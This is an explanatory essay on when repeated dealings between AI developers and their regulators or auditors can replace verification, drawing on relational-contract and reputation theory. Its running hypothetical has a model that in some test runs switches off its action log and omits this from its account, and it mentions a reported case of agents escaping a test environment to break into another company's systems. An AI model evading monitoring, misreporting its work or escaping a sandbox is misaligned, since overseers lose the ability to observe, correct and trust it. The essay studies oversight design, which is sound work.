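# When repeated dealings between AI developers and their overseers can replace verification, and when they fail

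## What does it mean to rely on a relationship instead of verification?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, know far more about those models than anyone outside. Their overseers (regulators, government testing institutes and independent auditors) work largely from what the developers report. An overseer that cannot check a report may still have grounds to believe it, because the developer will be back with another model in a few months and will want the same overseer's cooperation. A lie discovered before then would put that cooperation at risk. Game theorists and economists have studied such incentives since the late 1950s, often in dealings between firms and their suppliers or workers. For AI, the practical question is how much checking an overseer can safely leave out.

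Suppose that two weeks before a launch, a developer's safety team gives its new model a long programming task and deliberately includes a chance to switch off the log of its actions. In 6 of 200 runs, the model switches off the log and leaves this out of its account of the work. Some of the team think the test is too artificial to mean much, while others want to retrain the model and test it again, which would delay the launch by two months. The overseer has spent three weeks testing an earlier version through the ordinary query interface, saw nothing of the sort, and does not know that the 200 runs exist. If the developer leaves the 6 runs out of its report or passes them off as a software fault, that is concealment, which means withholding or misstating a fact that the overseer would want to know.

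### What the overseer can see and what it could prove

The overseer can see the developer's documents, the answers it gets in meetings, and how the earlier version behaves in the overseer's own tests. In court, it could prove only the wording of the documents and the contents of its saved test records. If an engineer turns evasive when asked about monitoring tests, for example, the overseer learns something that it can't prove to a judge. It takes what it can't see on trust, including that the report covers every relevant test and that the model on sale will behave like the version it tried.

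*Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) gives the standard terms. Private information is what only one party sees. Commonly observed facts are what all the parties see. Watson calls these facts "verifiable" if an outside enforcer, such as a court, can see them too. "Provable" is a safer word, since verification usually means checking whether something is true.

The difference between what people can observe and what they can prove matters even when nobody hides anything. In Watson's example, a worker chooses one of three projects. The manager sees the choice, but a court sees only a signal that is either good or bad, so an enforceable contract can pay a bonus only when the signal is good.

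| Project | Worker's cost | Manager's revenue | Joint gain | Chance of a good signal | Worker's expected net pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 19 | 8 | 1/2 | *b*/2 − 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1/4 | *b*/4 − 1 |
| 3 | 22 | 28 | 6 | 1 | *b* − 22 |

Project 1 is best for the worker and manager together. The worker prefers it to project 2 only if the bonus is at least 40, and to project 3 only if the bonus is at most 22, so no bonus satisfies both conditions. The manager knows which project the worker chose but cannot use that knowledge in court, so any reward for choosing project 1 has to come through how the two treat each other later. A fine for defective safety documents has a similar weakness, because it depends on what the documents look like, and a developer can produce good documents without telling the overseer everything. The overseer is also worse off than Watson's manager, because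 it has not seen the 200 runs, which are private information.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it launches a model. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but not deception in a test designed to elicit it, so the 6 runs need no incident report. They may still belong in the launch summary. If the developer wrote there only that it had tested for evasion of monitoring and judged the risk low, the state's Attorney General could sue over a materially misleading statement, for a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer would argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under the law. To rebut this, the Attorney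 General would probably need the team's logs and messages, and would first need a reason to investigate.

### Why checking is hard

Verification means establishing whether a report is true using evidence that does not depend on trusting the reporter. The overseer could verify the developer's report by running the log test itself on the final model, or by reading original records the developer had no chance to edit.

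Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Outsiders can learn about a released model even if its developer discloses little, because users complain and researchers probe it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that they have no such evidence about a model used only inside the company, so regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. A legal power to demand documents helps only officials who already know what to ask for and whom to ask. A developer could therefore understate the risks of its internal models, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns. Some of this secrecy is justified, because developers have trade secrets to protect and a detailed account of how a model could help build a weapon would itself be dangerous.

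Developers who give outsiders access tend to set narrow terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions fixed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

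Their experiments suggest that such limits on access matter most when the developer may be cheating. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether a simulated auditor could tell if a developer had reported a model's real response or substituted its response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive. For the more ordinary task of estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, extra queries and computing power helped more than access did. Small classifiers are very different from frontier models, but the substituted response is close to what worries the overseer here.

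Expertise is scarce too. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office's unit for the most advanced models is small, and that the pool of independent evaluators who could assess them is even smaller. A sound check also goes out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal system that a developer assesses in January and then retrains daily through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, yet under the state laws the developer sets the criteria for which changes it must disclose between its regular reports.

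In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system, queries several versions of it, reads a limited set of internal documents and accepts the company's written statements for much of the rest. At the highest, the auditor understands the company's systems, hardware and decisions well enough to rule out significant deception. In January 2026 they judged the lowest level achievable, expected the next by the middle of the year if the necessary investment came, and considered the top two beyond existing methods. Audits at the lower two levels may catch mistakes, they write, but are less likely to catch fraud. This is a serious limit, because a developer that hides the 6 runs does so deliberately. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and so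 have an interest in demand for audits, which makes their admission of this limit more credible.

Checks that fall short of that standard are still useful. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in tests before launch, which developers then fixed. But those developers had agreed to the tests.

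### The vocabulary of repeated dealings

A repeated game is a model in which the same parties deal with each other more than once and can base how they treat each other on past conduct. Each launch is one round, in which the developer reports and the overseer decides how closely to check. Both remember what happened when they reach the next launch.

The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives the next launch relative to this one when it decides what to do today. With δ = 0.9, a loss of 100 at the next launch counts like a loss of 90 today, and the same loss one launch later counts like 81. The factor also includes the chance that there will be a next launch under the same overseer. If the developer sees a one-in-five chance that a new government will abolish the overseer before then, its δ falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

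The relationship value, *v*, is what a party gains in each period from continued cooperation compared with its breakdown. A code of practice under the EU AI Act, signed by most of the leading developers, provides a real example. Christoph notes that the European Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories increased trust, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. A developer that values this lighter treatment could lose it if cooperation broke down.

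The developer loses the benefits of the relationship only if someone discovers the concealment. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that a given act of concealment is later discovered. The overseer might learn of the 6 runs because a customer notices the model doing the same thing after launch, or because a member of the safety team tells them. SB 53 makes it a little easier for employees to speak up by barring developers from retaliating against those responsible for assessing critical safety risks who report a violation of the law to the Attorney General.

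A relational contract is an understanding that no court enforces. It holds only while each side values the relationship more than what it could gain by breaking the understanding, a requirement that economists call the self-enforcement condition. Watson traces the term "relational contract" to legal scholars, chiefly Macaulay in 1963 and Macneil in 1978, and lists regulators and firms among the relationships that economists have since modelled this way. An AI developer, for example, might agree to tell its overseer about bad results early, and the overseer might agree to talk to the developer before going public or asking for a delay.

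"Reputation" has two meanings in this literature. The first is what others believe about a party's type. The overseer does not know whether the company always reports bad results or reports them only when convenient, and an early call about the 6 runs makes the first possibility seem more likely. The second is the good treatment a party keeps by acting as expected. Here the overseer already assumes the company is self-interested, and goes easy on it only as long as its reports hold up. A discovered lie damages both kinds of reputation, but the overseer learns about the company's type only in the first case.

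### Verification, trust, and trust with checks

An overseer that relied on verification alone would give no weight to anything it had not checked. To avoid missing tests that nobody mentioned, it would need standing access to every internal test and a full account of what the developer's hardware was doing, a level of access that no audit yet provides.

An overseer that relies on trust alone accepts reports without checking them. California's regular summaries of risk from internal use come close to this. Kwon and Casper found that the state receives the summaries without the underlying data and has no independent way to verify them. In the extreme case where nothing ever leaks, a developer that leaves out the 6 runs loses nothing, however many launches lie ahead, because the overseer never learns of the omission. Repeated dealings alone then give the developer no reason to report honestly.

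The relationship can replace some verification when the overseer backs its trust with occasional checks. The overseer accepts most reports as they stand, verifies a few closely, and compares the records with what the developer wrote after an incident occurs. Next spring, for example, it might ask for the complete logs of one safety test from each of the last three launches. Because the developer can't predict which test the overseer will choose, it has a reason to be accurate even in reports the overseer never opens, provided that it would lose something it values if caught. The checks must also be able to detect omissions, which an auditor who reads only documents the developer selected will probably miss.

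### Who oversees developers in December 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers, under the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require a developer to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn in serious cases, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, provides for a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation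 and $3 million for later ones. It and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The British and American testing institutes examine some models before launch, with the developers' consent. Hired evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for funding. Embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company, are now under discussion. Developers have also made voluntary promises in an accord with the White House.

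Even the AI Office relies first on its relationship with developers. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with them as a first tool of choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It could demand the records of every monitoring test from the developer with the 6 bad runs, but only if an official thought to ask for them. Christoph notes that a developer faces a fine if it answers such a demand with incomplete or misleading information.

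## When does honest reporting pay better than concealment?

A developer that reports the 6 bad runs to its overseer must retrain the model and launch two months late. If it omits them, it can launch on time but risks its standing with the overseer. A purely self-interested developer would weigh the profit from those two months against what it expects to lose if the truth comes out. Some developers would report the runs anyway, because their staff think it's right. The overseer can't easily tell which developers would do so, so it needs to know when self-interest alone would be enough to make a developer report.

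### The self-enforcement condition

Let *g* be the developer's gain from concealment, here the profit from launching two months earlier. As long as the overseer trusts it, the developer gains the relationship value *v* from lighter treatment at every launch. If it conceals the runs, it keeps *g* whatever happens later. With probability *p*, someone discovers the concealment before the next launch, and the overseer then permanently stops trusting the developer.

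The developer would then lose *v* at the next launch, which is worth δ*v* today, *v* at the launch after that, worth δ²*v*, and so on. The sum δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + … comes to δ*v*/(1 − δ). Since the developer suffers this loss only with probability *p*, honesty pays at least as well as concealment if

*g* ≤ δ*pv*/(1 − δ).

Suppose that *v* is 10 (in millions of dollars, say) and *p* is 0.2. At δ = 0.9, the future of the relationship is worth 90 today, and a one-in-five chance of losing it outweighs any gain up to 18. At δ = 0.5, it is worth only 10, so the developer will conceal for any gain above 2. The table gives the largest gain the developer would resist for other values of *p*. The middle column covers the earlier case of a developer that fears a new government may abolish its overseer.

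| Chance of discovery (*p*) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.72 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 5.1 | 18 |
| 1 | 10 | 25.7 | 90 |

A developer might instead plan to conceal something at every launch until it gets caught, after which it earns neither *v* nor *g*. The condition stays the same. At δ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, an honest developer's stream of 10 per launch is worth 100 today, counting the present launch. A habitual concealer with *g* = 18 earns 28 per launch, but its relationship has a 0.8 chance of surviving each launch, so its stream is also worth 100. If *g* rises to 20, habitual concealment is worth 107, more than honest reporting.

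Repetition multiplies the deterrent effect of a small chance of discovery by δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 1 at δ = 0.5. A patient developer (δ = 0.9) facing a 5 percent chance of discovery therefore resists a larger temptation to conceal than an impatient one (δ = 0.5) facing a 20 percent chance. But repetition has no deterrent effect if there is no chance of discovery, so every entry in the top row of the table is zero and would stay zero at δ = 0.99.

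An overseer that has some idea of the other quantities can calculate the lowest probability of discovery that keeps the developer honest, which is *p* = *g*(1 − δ)/(δ*v*). For *g* = 5 and *v* = 10, that is about 0.06 at δ = 0.9 and 0.5 at δ = 0.5. If the result is above 1, even certain discovery would not deter concealment. This could easily happen in AI, because two months of sales of a leading model are probably worth far more to a developer than fewer document requests from a regulator.

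Two of the assumptions overstate how well the overseer can deter concealment. The overseer can hardly distrust one of a handful of leading developers forever. If it restores normal treatment after three launches, the largest gain from concealment that the developer would resist at δ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2 falls from 18 to 4.9. Discovery may also come late, and a delay of one launch lowers the limit from 18 to 16.2 for the patient developer and from 2 to 1 for the impatient one. The decision also depends on the value of *p* that the developer's managers believe, and they know better than the overseer how many employees have seen the logs.

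### Many outcomes are possible, including bad ones

The condition is a version of a standard one that *Relational Contracts* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2023), a review of the evidence, derives for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns *C* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns *D*. If any defection ends cooperation for good, both keep cooperating when δ(*C* − *P*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *D* − *C*. Here *C* − *P* is the relationship value, *D* − *C* is the gain from cheating, and *p* is 1 because each player always sees what the other did.

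The most general result of this kind is the folk theorem, which *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out in several versions. If the players are patient enough, then for any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, the endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium with that outcome on average. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own plan. In the simplest proof, everyone follows the agreed plan until somebody departs from it, and the others then hold that player to its lowest payoff forever. In a milder version, due to Friedman, the players go back to how they would behave if they met only once. The overseer's threat here is of this milder kind, a return to ordinary distrust.

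A small increase in patience can make cooperation possible. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium when the discount factor δ is below 1/2 is for both players to defect every time. When δ reaches 1/2, there are many other equilibria, including one in which both always cooperate.

The versions of the theorem above assume that players can see what the others did in the past, but an overseer cannot see which tests a developer left out. Later theorists extended the result to hidden actions, provided that the signals everyone sees are enough to identify statistically who deviated. The extended result therefore does not cover an omission that leaves no trace in those signals.

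The theorem also allows bad equilibria. In one, the overseer disbelieves every report, so the developer gains nothing by being honest, and because the developer is never honest, the overseer is right to disbelieve it. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In another, the developer reports only results that are easy to accept, and the overseer avoids asking about the rest. Both may prefer this to open conflict, even though the public, which is not a player in the game, bears the risk.

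The same incentives hold cartels together. Macchiavello and Morjaria describe a study of the Colombian energy market by Bernasconi and colleagues, who found that some firms' bids collapsed as soon as the authorities announced a transparency reform that would make collusion harder to sustain, even before it took effect. These firms had been cooperating through repeated dealings at their customers' expense.

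Macchiavello and Morjaria report that laboratory experiments generally find more cooperation when the condition holds than when it doesn't, but still much less than the theory allows. One reason they suggest is that the condition leaves out what a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects. A cautious player will care about that loss, which for an overseer could be the general release of a dangerous model.

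The parties also need a shared idea of what cooperation requires. The two economists recall a Kenyan flower exporter telling them that firms write contracts so that they never need to use them. He meant that a contract makes clear what each side expects. A developer whose staff honestly disagree about whether 6 runs in an artificial test are worth reporting lacks a clear idea of what cooperation requires, and a larger *v* won't provide one.

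### The most a relationship can promise or threaten

The value of the relationship limits how far an overseer can make up for a low chance of discovery with bigger rewards and harsher punishments. Levin showed in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) that promised rewards and punishments cannot exceed that value, because a party that owes more would rather walk away.

Suppose the overseer promises a quick review to a developer that volunteers bad results, and an extra round of testing to one that doesn't. Once it has the bad results, the overseer might be tempted to drop the quick review, and will keep its word only if the developer's future candour is worth more than the effort saved. The developer will accept the extra testing only if the relationship is worth more to it than the delay. The gap between the best and worst treatment therefore can't exceed the present value of what the two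 together would lose if the relationship ended. If the relationship is worth 10 per launch to the developer and 5 to the overseer, the gap can be at most 135 when the discount factor δ is 0.9, and 15 when it is 0.5.

Even this is optimistic for AI. In Levin's model, the party with more at stake can pay the other to compensate it. A regulator can't pay a developer for its honesty, let alone take money from it, so each side has to find its own promises worth keeping. At δ = 0.5, the overseer will give up at most 5 to keep its word, and the developer at most 10. This limit matters most for a government institute that tests models only with the developer's consent. If the institute responds to a discovered lie by asking for a six-month delay, the developer may stop sending it models. Legal penalties can apply even if the developer wants to leave, but they require proof.

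The parties may not know how large a promise their relationship can support. Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a principal, the party that promises payment, who alone knows how well she would do outside the relationship. If she sets the terms, she wants to understate her alternatives, because the other party will believe larger promises from someone who seems to need the relationship, and she can then break them. If the other party sets the terms, she wants to overstate her alternatives to get a better deal. Developers could have similar motives. A developer that calls an institute's tests indispensable while offering it generous access may be understating how easily it could do without them, and one that hints it could launch immediately without any tests may be bluffing.

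### Honest mistakes that look like lies

So far we have assumed that the overseer withdraws its trust only after a real concealment. In practice, the evidence will often be ambiguous. For example, a customer might report that the new model has switched off a log, and the developer might reply, perhaps truthfully, that its tests never showed this.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analysed this problem for cartels. In the model, firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but no firm can see how much the others produce. Each sees only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats but also if demand is weak. The firms settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

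In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so when the price drops they all understand that demand was weak. They punish one another anyway, because if a low price carried no penalty, each firm would start to overproduce. In a numerical example with weekly prices, the firms have a 2.5 percent chance each week of setting off ten weeks of competition. This happens about once a year, so they spend about a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none of them has cheated. Green and Porter chose figures close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

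The condition for honest reporting can take this in. Let *p* now be the chance that an incident like the customer's report follows a concealment, and *q* the chance that one follows an honest report because the developer missed the fault. If the overseer cannot tell the two cases apart and ends the relationship after any such incident, honesty pays if

*g* ≤ δ(*p* − *q*)*v*/(1 − δ + δ*q*).

False alarms weaken the incentive to report honestly. They reduce the extra risk that concealment brings, and they make an honest developer's future less valuable, since it may lose the relationship through bad luck. With *v* = 10, δ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, a false-alarm rate *q* of only 0.05 lowers the largest gain resisted from 18 to 9.3, and an honest developer loses the relationship after 20 launches on average. If the overseer excuses half of all incidents at random, honest relationships last 40 launches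 on average, but the largest gain the developer resists drops to 5.5. If the overseer instead excuses every incident that has a plausible explanation, it never punishes an honest mistake, but it also fails to punish any liar who can offer such an explanation.

Green and Porter's cartel softens the dilemma by making its punishments temporary. An overseer could do the same by scrutinizing the next two launches more closely instead of making a permanent break, but it would still have to impose that scrutiny on a company it believes to be honest. Cartel members punish each other readily because once the others start competing, each firm does best by competing too. An official has to explain to a minister and the company's lawyers why a developer should suffer for an incident that was probably nobody's fault, and will be strongly tempted to excuse it. Only better evidence resolves the dilemma,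 because an investigation that separates missed faults from hidden ones lowers *q* without lowering *p*.

### Several overseers acting together

A developer that deals with several overseers has more to lose from a lie if they all respond to it. Suppose the developer's relationship with the AI Office is worth 10 per launch, its relationship with a testing institute is worth 6, and its relationship with an independent auditor is worth 4. If only the AI Office reacts to a discovered concealment, then at δ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2 the developer will resist concealing for gains of up to 18. If all three react, *v* is 20 and the limit doubles to 36. Concealment may also be more likely to be discovered, because the three overseers look for different things.

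Joint punishment works best when a concealment brings the same gain however many overseers it deceives. Leaving out the 6 runs, for example, saves the developer two months whether one body reads the report or three do. Joint punishment may help much less if the developer has a separate secret to keep from each body. Lying to one would already put all three relationships at risk, so the developer might as well lie to all three and collect all three gains.

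In separate work on employment, Levin compared a firm making one joint promise to its whole workforce with a firm making separate promises to individuals or groups. The joint promise may motivate people more, but it can make changes harder. Overseers that jointly threaten to withdraw their trust would face the same trade-off. If the auditor becomes convinced that an omission was innocent, it can't restore trust on its own without weakening the shared threat. The developer would also lose its standing with every overseer after a false alarm at one.

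The other overseers must also hear of the lie. In the Kenyan flower trade, exporters cluster in a few places and can warn one another about buyers who cheat, while the buyers are scattered across many countries and find it harder to share information about exporters. AI overseers are more like the buyers, because they work in different jurisdictions and confidentiality terms may forbid them to share what they learn. OpenAI's right to redact the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in gave it some control over what other overseers could learn.

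### A test in the Kenyan rose trade

All the numbers so far are invented, because nobody has measured *v* for an AI developer. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, measured it for Kenyan rose exporters and their foreign buyers. Roses spoil quickly and cross borders, so courts are of little use. The buyer can refuse to pay and claim that the flowers arrived in poor condition, and the exporter can insist that they were fine. Of 74 producers surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality or delivery schedules.

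Exporters can also sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where the public price helps measure the temptation to cheat. An exporter who breaks a promise can sell the roses at the auction price instead of the agreed one, while a buyer who cheats can keep the roses without paying. Together, these temptations equal the auction value of the promised roses. They are usually largest around Valentine's Day or another holiday when people give flowers, because prices and volumes peak then. *The value of international business relationships*, a summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, describes a relationship as "only as valuable as the largest temptation it can resist". If the parties still keep their word in the peak week, their future dealings must be worth at least the auction value of the roses promised for that week.

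Macchiavello and Morjaria used customs records of every rose export over four seasons, from August 2004 to August 2008, and focused on 189 established relationships. In the season before the shock described below, the average relationship was worth at least 3.8 times its average weekly revenue, and the exporter's share was worth at least 1.6 times.

They then tested whether the value of the relationship limits trade. If it does, an unexpected 10 percent rise in the auction price should cut the quantity traded in the peak week by about 10 percent, so that the total temptation stays the same. They estimated a cut of 9.4 percent. The margin of error is wide enough to include much weaker responses, but two other patterns also fit the theory. The value of the peak-week roses barely moved with the auction price, and relationships did not break up more often when prices were high.

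The shock came in January 2008, when violence after a disputed election drove workers away from many farms. None of the surveyed producers had expected it, and those in the affected regions lost half their workers on average. They could not supply everyone, and they gave up money to protect their relationships with regular buyers. Their auction sales fell by about 50 percent, but their deliveries to regular buyers fell by only about 16 percent, even though auction prices were higher than what most regular buyers paid.

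Exporters' deliveries held up best in relationships with about 500 past shipments, and less well in newer and older ones. A new relationship was not yet worth much. In the oldest, the economists argue, the buyer was so sure of the exporter that one failure would hardly change its mind. "Reputation" here means what buyers believe about the exporter's type. A model based on enforcement alone does not predict this pattern.

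The rose study covers relationships that mostly held. A later review by the same researchers describes a study by Blouin and Macchiavello that documents broken contracts among coffee exporters. It followed about 800 advance sales by more than 300 exporters in 21 countries. Some contracts fixed the price, while others followed the world price. After an unexpected jump in the world price, exporters with fixed-price contracts had more to gain by selling elsewhere and defaulted more often, while those whose price followed the market did not. The researchers estimate that about half of the defaults were opportunistic. The self-enforcement condition predicts such defaults when *g* suddenly exceeds the value of continuing the relationship.

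An overseer could likewise look for the largest temptation a developer has resisted. If a developer once volunteered a result that delayed it by two months, then its relationship with the overseer, together with its conscience and its fear of the law, was enough to outweigh the benefit of avoiding that delay. Ten prompt reports of trivial faults would show much less. The overseer would have to estimate the gain from concealment itself, because there is no auction price to measure it. It would also have only a few developers and a few launches a year to learn from, and unlike a rose buyer, who can switch suppliers, it could not replace a developer that let it down.

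The biggest difference is how likely the other side is to notice a problem. A buyer whose roses don't arrive knows within days, even if it could never prove in court who was at fault, so *p* is close to 1. The Kenyan relationships worked without proof, but the overseer of the 6 bad runs doesn't know that anything is missing. If rose buyers noticed only one missing delivery in twenty, a relationship worth 3.8 weeks' revenue could outweigh a temptation of only about a fifth of a week's revenue, or little more than a day's trade.

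## What can a record of honest reports prove?

Self-interest may not be enough to make a developer report the 6 runs, so it matters a lot whether the developer is committed, and reports every relevant result even when that hurts it, or strategic, and reports only what benefits it. The overseer's main evidence of which kind it is dealing with is the developer's record. Suppose the overseer has closely checked twenty past reports and found all of them honest.

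The value of that record depends on what a strategic developer would have done in the same twenty cases. Suppose the overseer initially thinks the two types are equally likely, and that a strategic developer had a 95 percent chance of being honest in each case. A committed developer would always produce twenty honest reports, and a strategic one would do so with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. By Bayes' rule, the overseer's belief that the developer is committed rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36), or about 0.74. If a strategic developer would always have been honest in such cases because it had nothing worth hiding, both types would produce the same record, and the belief would stay at 0.5 however long the record got.

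| How often a strategic developer would be honest | Belief after 4 checked reports | After 20 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Only the reports an overseer checks give it evidence that a developer is honest. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, models a receiver who can either trust a message or spend resources checking it. The receiver's belief in the sender's honesty rises when a check shows the message was true, and stays the same when the receiver trusts without checking. (The checks are public, so they also build the receiver's own reputation for vigilance.) An overseer that received twenty reports and checked four of them should therefore put the probability that the developer is honest at 0.55.

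Even a belief of 0.74 that the developer is honest can mislead the overseer, because routine reports are much more likely to be honest than reports a strategic developer has reason to hide. The chance that the developer's next routine report is honest is 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.95, or about 99 percent. But if a strategic developer would certainly hide the 6 runs, the chance that the overseer receives a report of them is only 74 percent. One disclosure against the developer's interest can be stronger evidence than the whole routine record. If a strategic developer would volunteer a result only one time in five when doing so delays its launch by two months, a single such disclosure raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.83.

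### Why a strategic developer builds the same record

These calculations treat the strategic developer's honesty rate as fixed. But the developer knows that the overseer is drawing conclusions from its behaviour, and can choose to be honest for that reason. Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, worked out the consequences in 1982. Wolitzky's *Lecture 9* (2024), from a course at MIT, sets out their argument using a chain store that faces possible competitors one after another. When a competitor enters the market, the store can fight, which hurts both, or accommodate it.

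If everyone knows that the store only wants profit, it will accommodate the last competitor, because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the second-to-last competitor would then deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier competitor, so they all enter. Yet a competitor that has watched the store fight a hundred times would surely hesitate. The model can explain this hesitation if it includes a small chance that the store is a tough type that always fights. An ordinary store then fights too, because accommodating even once would show that it isn't tough and lead all the remaining competitors to enter. Competitors foresee this and stay out until the last few rounds. The number of those rounds depends on the initial chance that the store is tough, not on the length of the game.

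Even a small chance that a developer is committed to honest reporting can help the overseer, because it can keep a strategic developer honest for most of the relationship. But the more closely a strategic developer imitates a committed one, the less the overseer can learn from the record about which type it is dealing with.

Fudenberg and Levine later showed that others can doubt a player that always behaves like the committed type for only a limited number of rounds. Suppose the overseer relaxes only when it thinks the next report is at least 90 percent likely to be honest. Each time it thinks honesty is less likely than that and the report turns out to be honest, Bayes' rule multiplies its belief in the committed type by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Since a belief can't exceed 1, this can happen at most 6 times if the belief starts at 0.5, and at most 43 times if it starts at 0.01. A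 fixed number of doubtful rounds matters little to a very patient player, so it can count on getting nearly as much as it would with full trust.

AI developers may not be patient enough. At δ = 0.9, the launches after the first 6 carry 53 percent of the total weight a developer gives its future, and those after the first 43 carry about 1 percent. So a developer that starts under heavy suspicion would gain almost nothing by waiting for the doubts to end. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) adds that a relationship that could break off early may not last long enough for a player to build a reputation.

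Fudenberg and Levine's opponents each play only once, so they need to know only what the player will do next. A long record does convince them of that, though not necessarily of the player's type. But an overseer that stays for years also needs to know how the developer would behave if the checks became lighter. Wolitzky explains that a long-lived opponent can suspect that the good behaviour will stop as soon as it responds with trust, and no amount of good behaviour before then refutes the suspicion. Twenty honest reports under close scrutiny are therefore weak evidence that the twenty-first will be honest under light scrutiny. The overseer could get better evidence by checking lightly at some launches and examining the original records later.

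### Trust built on small matters and spent on large ones

A dishonest adviser can also imitate an honest one to prepare for a lie. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser without knowing the adviser's motives. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each decision the listener learns whether the advice was true, so a single lie permanently exposes an enemy. An enemy can keep its influence only by giving useful advice, which works against its own interests. Doing so is worthwhile only if the enemy can later use that influence to lie about something important enough.

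In a version with two decisions, the listener must estimate each time whether the answer to a question is 0 or 1, may hedge by choosing a number in between, and loses the square of the error. Losses on the second decision count *x* times as much as losses on the first. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the listener loses. Suppose the listener is 80 percent sure that the adviser is a friend, and expects even an enemy to be truthful the first time.

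- An enemy that lies at once gains 1, because the listener follows the advice completely. The listener then ignores its second piece of advice and chooses 1/2, which gives the enemy another *x*/4.
- An enemy that tells the truth first gains nothing from the first decision. The listener then trusts its second piece of advice to the extent of 0.8, so a lie there brings 0.64*x*.

An enemy does better by waiting if 0.64*x* is more than 1 + *x*/4, that is, when *x* is above about 2.6. Every enemy then tells the truth about the small matter and lies about the large one. A listener who understands this learns nothing from the first piece of advice and remains 80 percent sure of the adviser. If the listener starts only 60 percent sure, there is less trust to exploit, so the second decision has to be about nine times as important as the first before every enemy waits.

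A developer would suffer from a catastrophe too and shares many of the overseer's aims, so it is not an enemy in Sobel's sense. But their interests may be directly opposed on whether to delay a launch by two months. If none of the developer's twenty honest reports would have delayed a launch, they resemble the enemy's first piece of advice, and the report on the 6 runs resembles the second. Summing up this line of research, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which then destroys the trust. Here the trust may survive, because the overseer may never find out about the runs.

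In Sobel's model, a false report proves bad faith. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. A false statement may then be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate a market repeatedly without anyone being sure of it.

Suppose a committed developer's safety assessments are wrong 10 percent of the time because its tests are imperfect. A strategic developer with equally good tests also reports the opposite of what it found in one report out of five, so its assessments are wrong 26 percent of the time. One wrong assessment lowers the overseer's belief that the developer is committed from 0.5 to 0.28, whereas in Sobel's model it would fall to zero. Five correct assessments then raise the belief back above 0.5.

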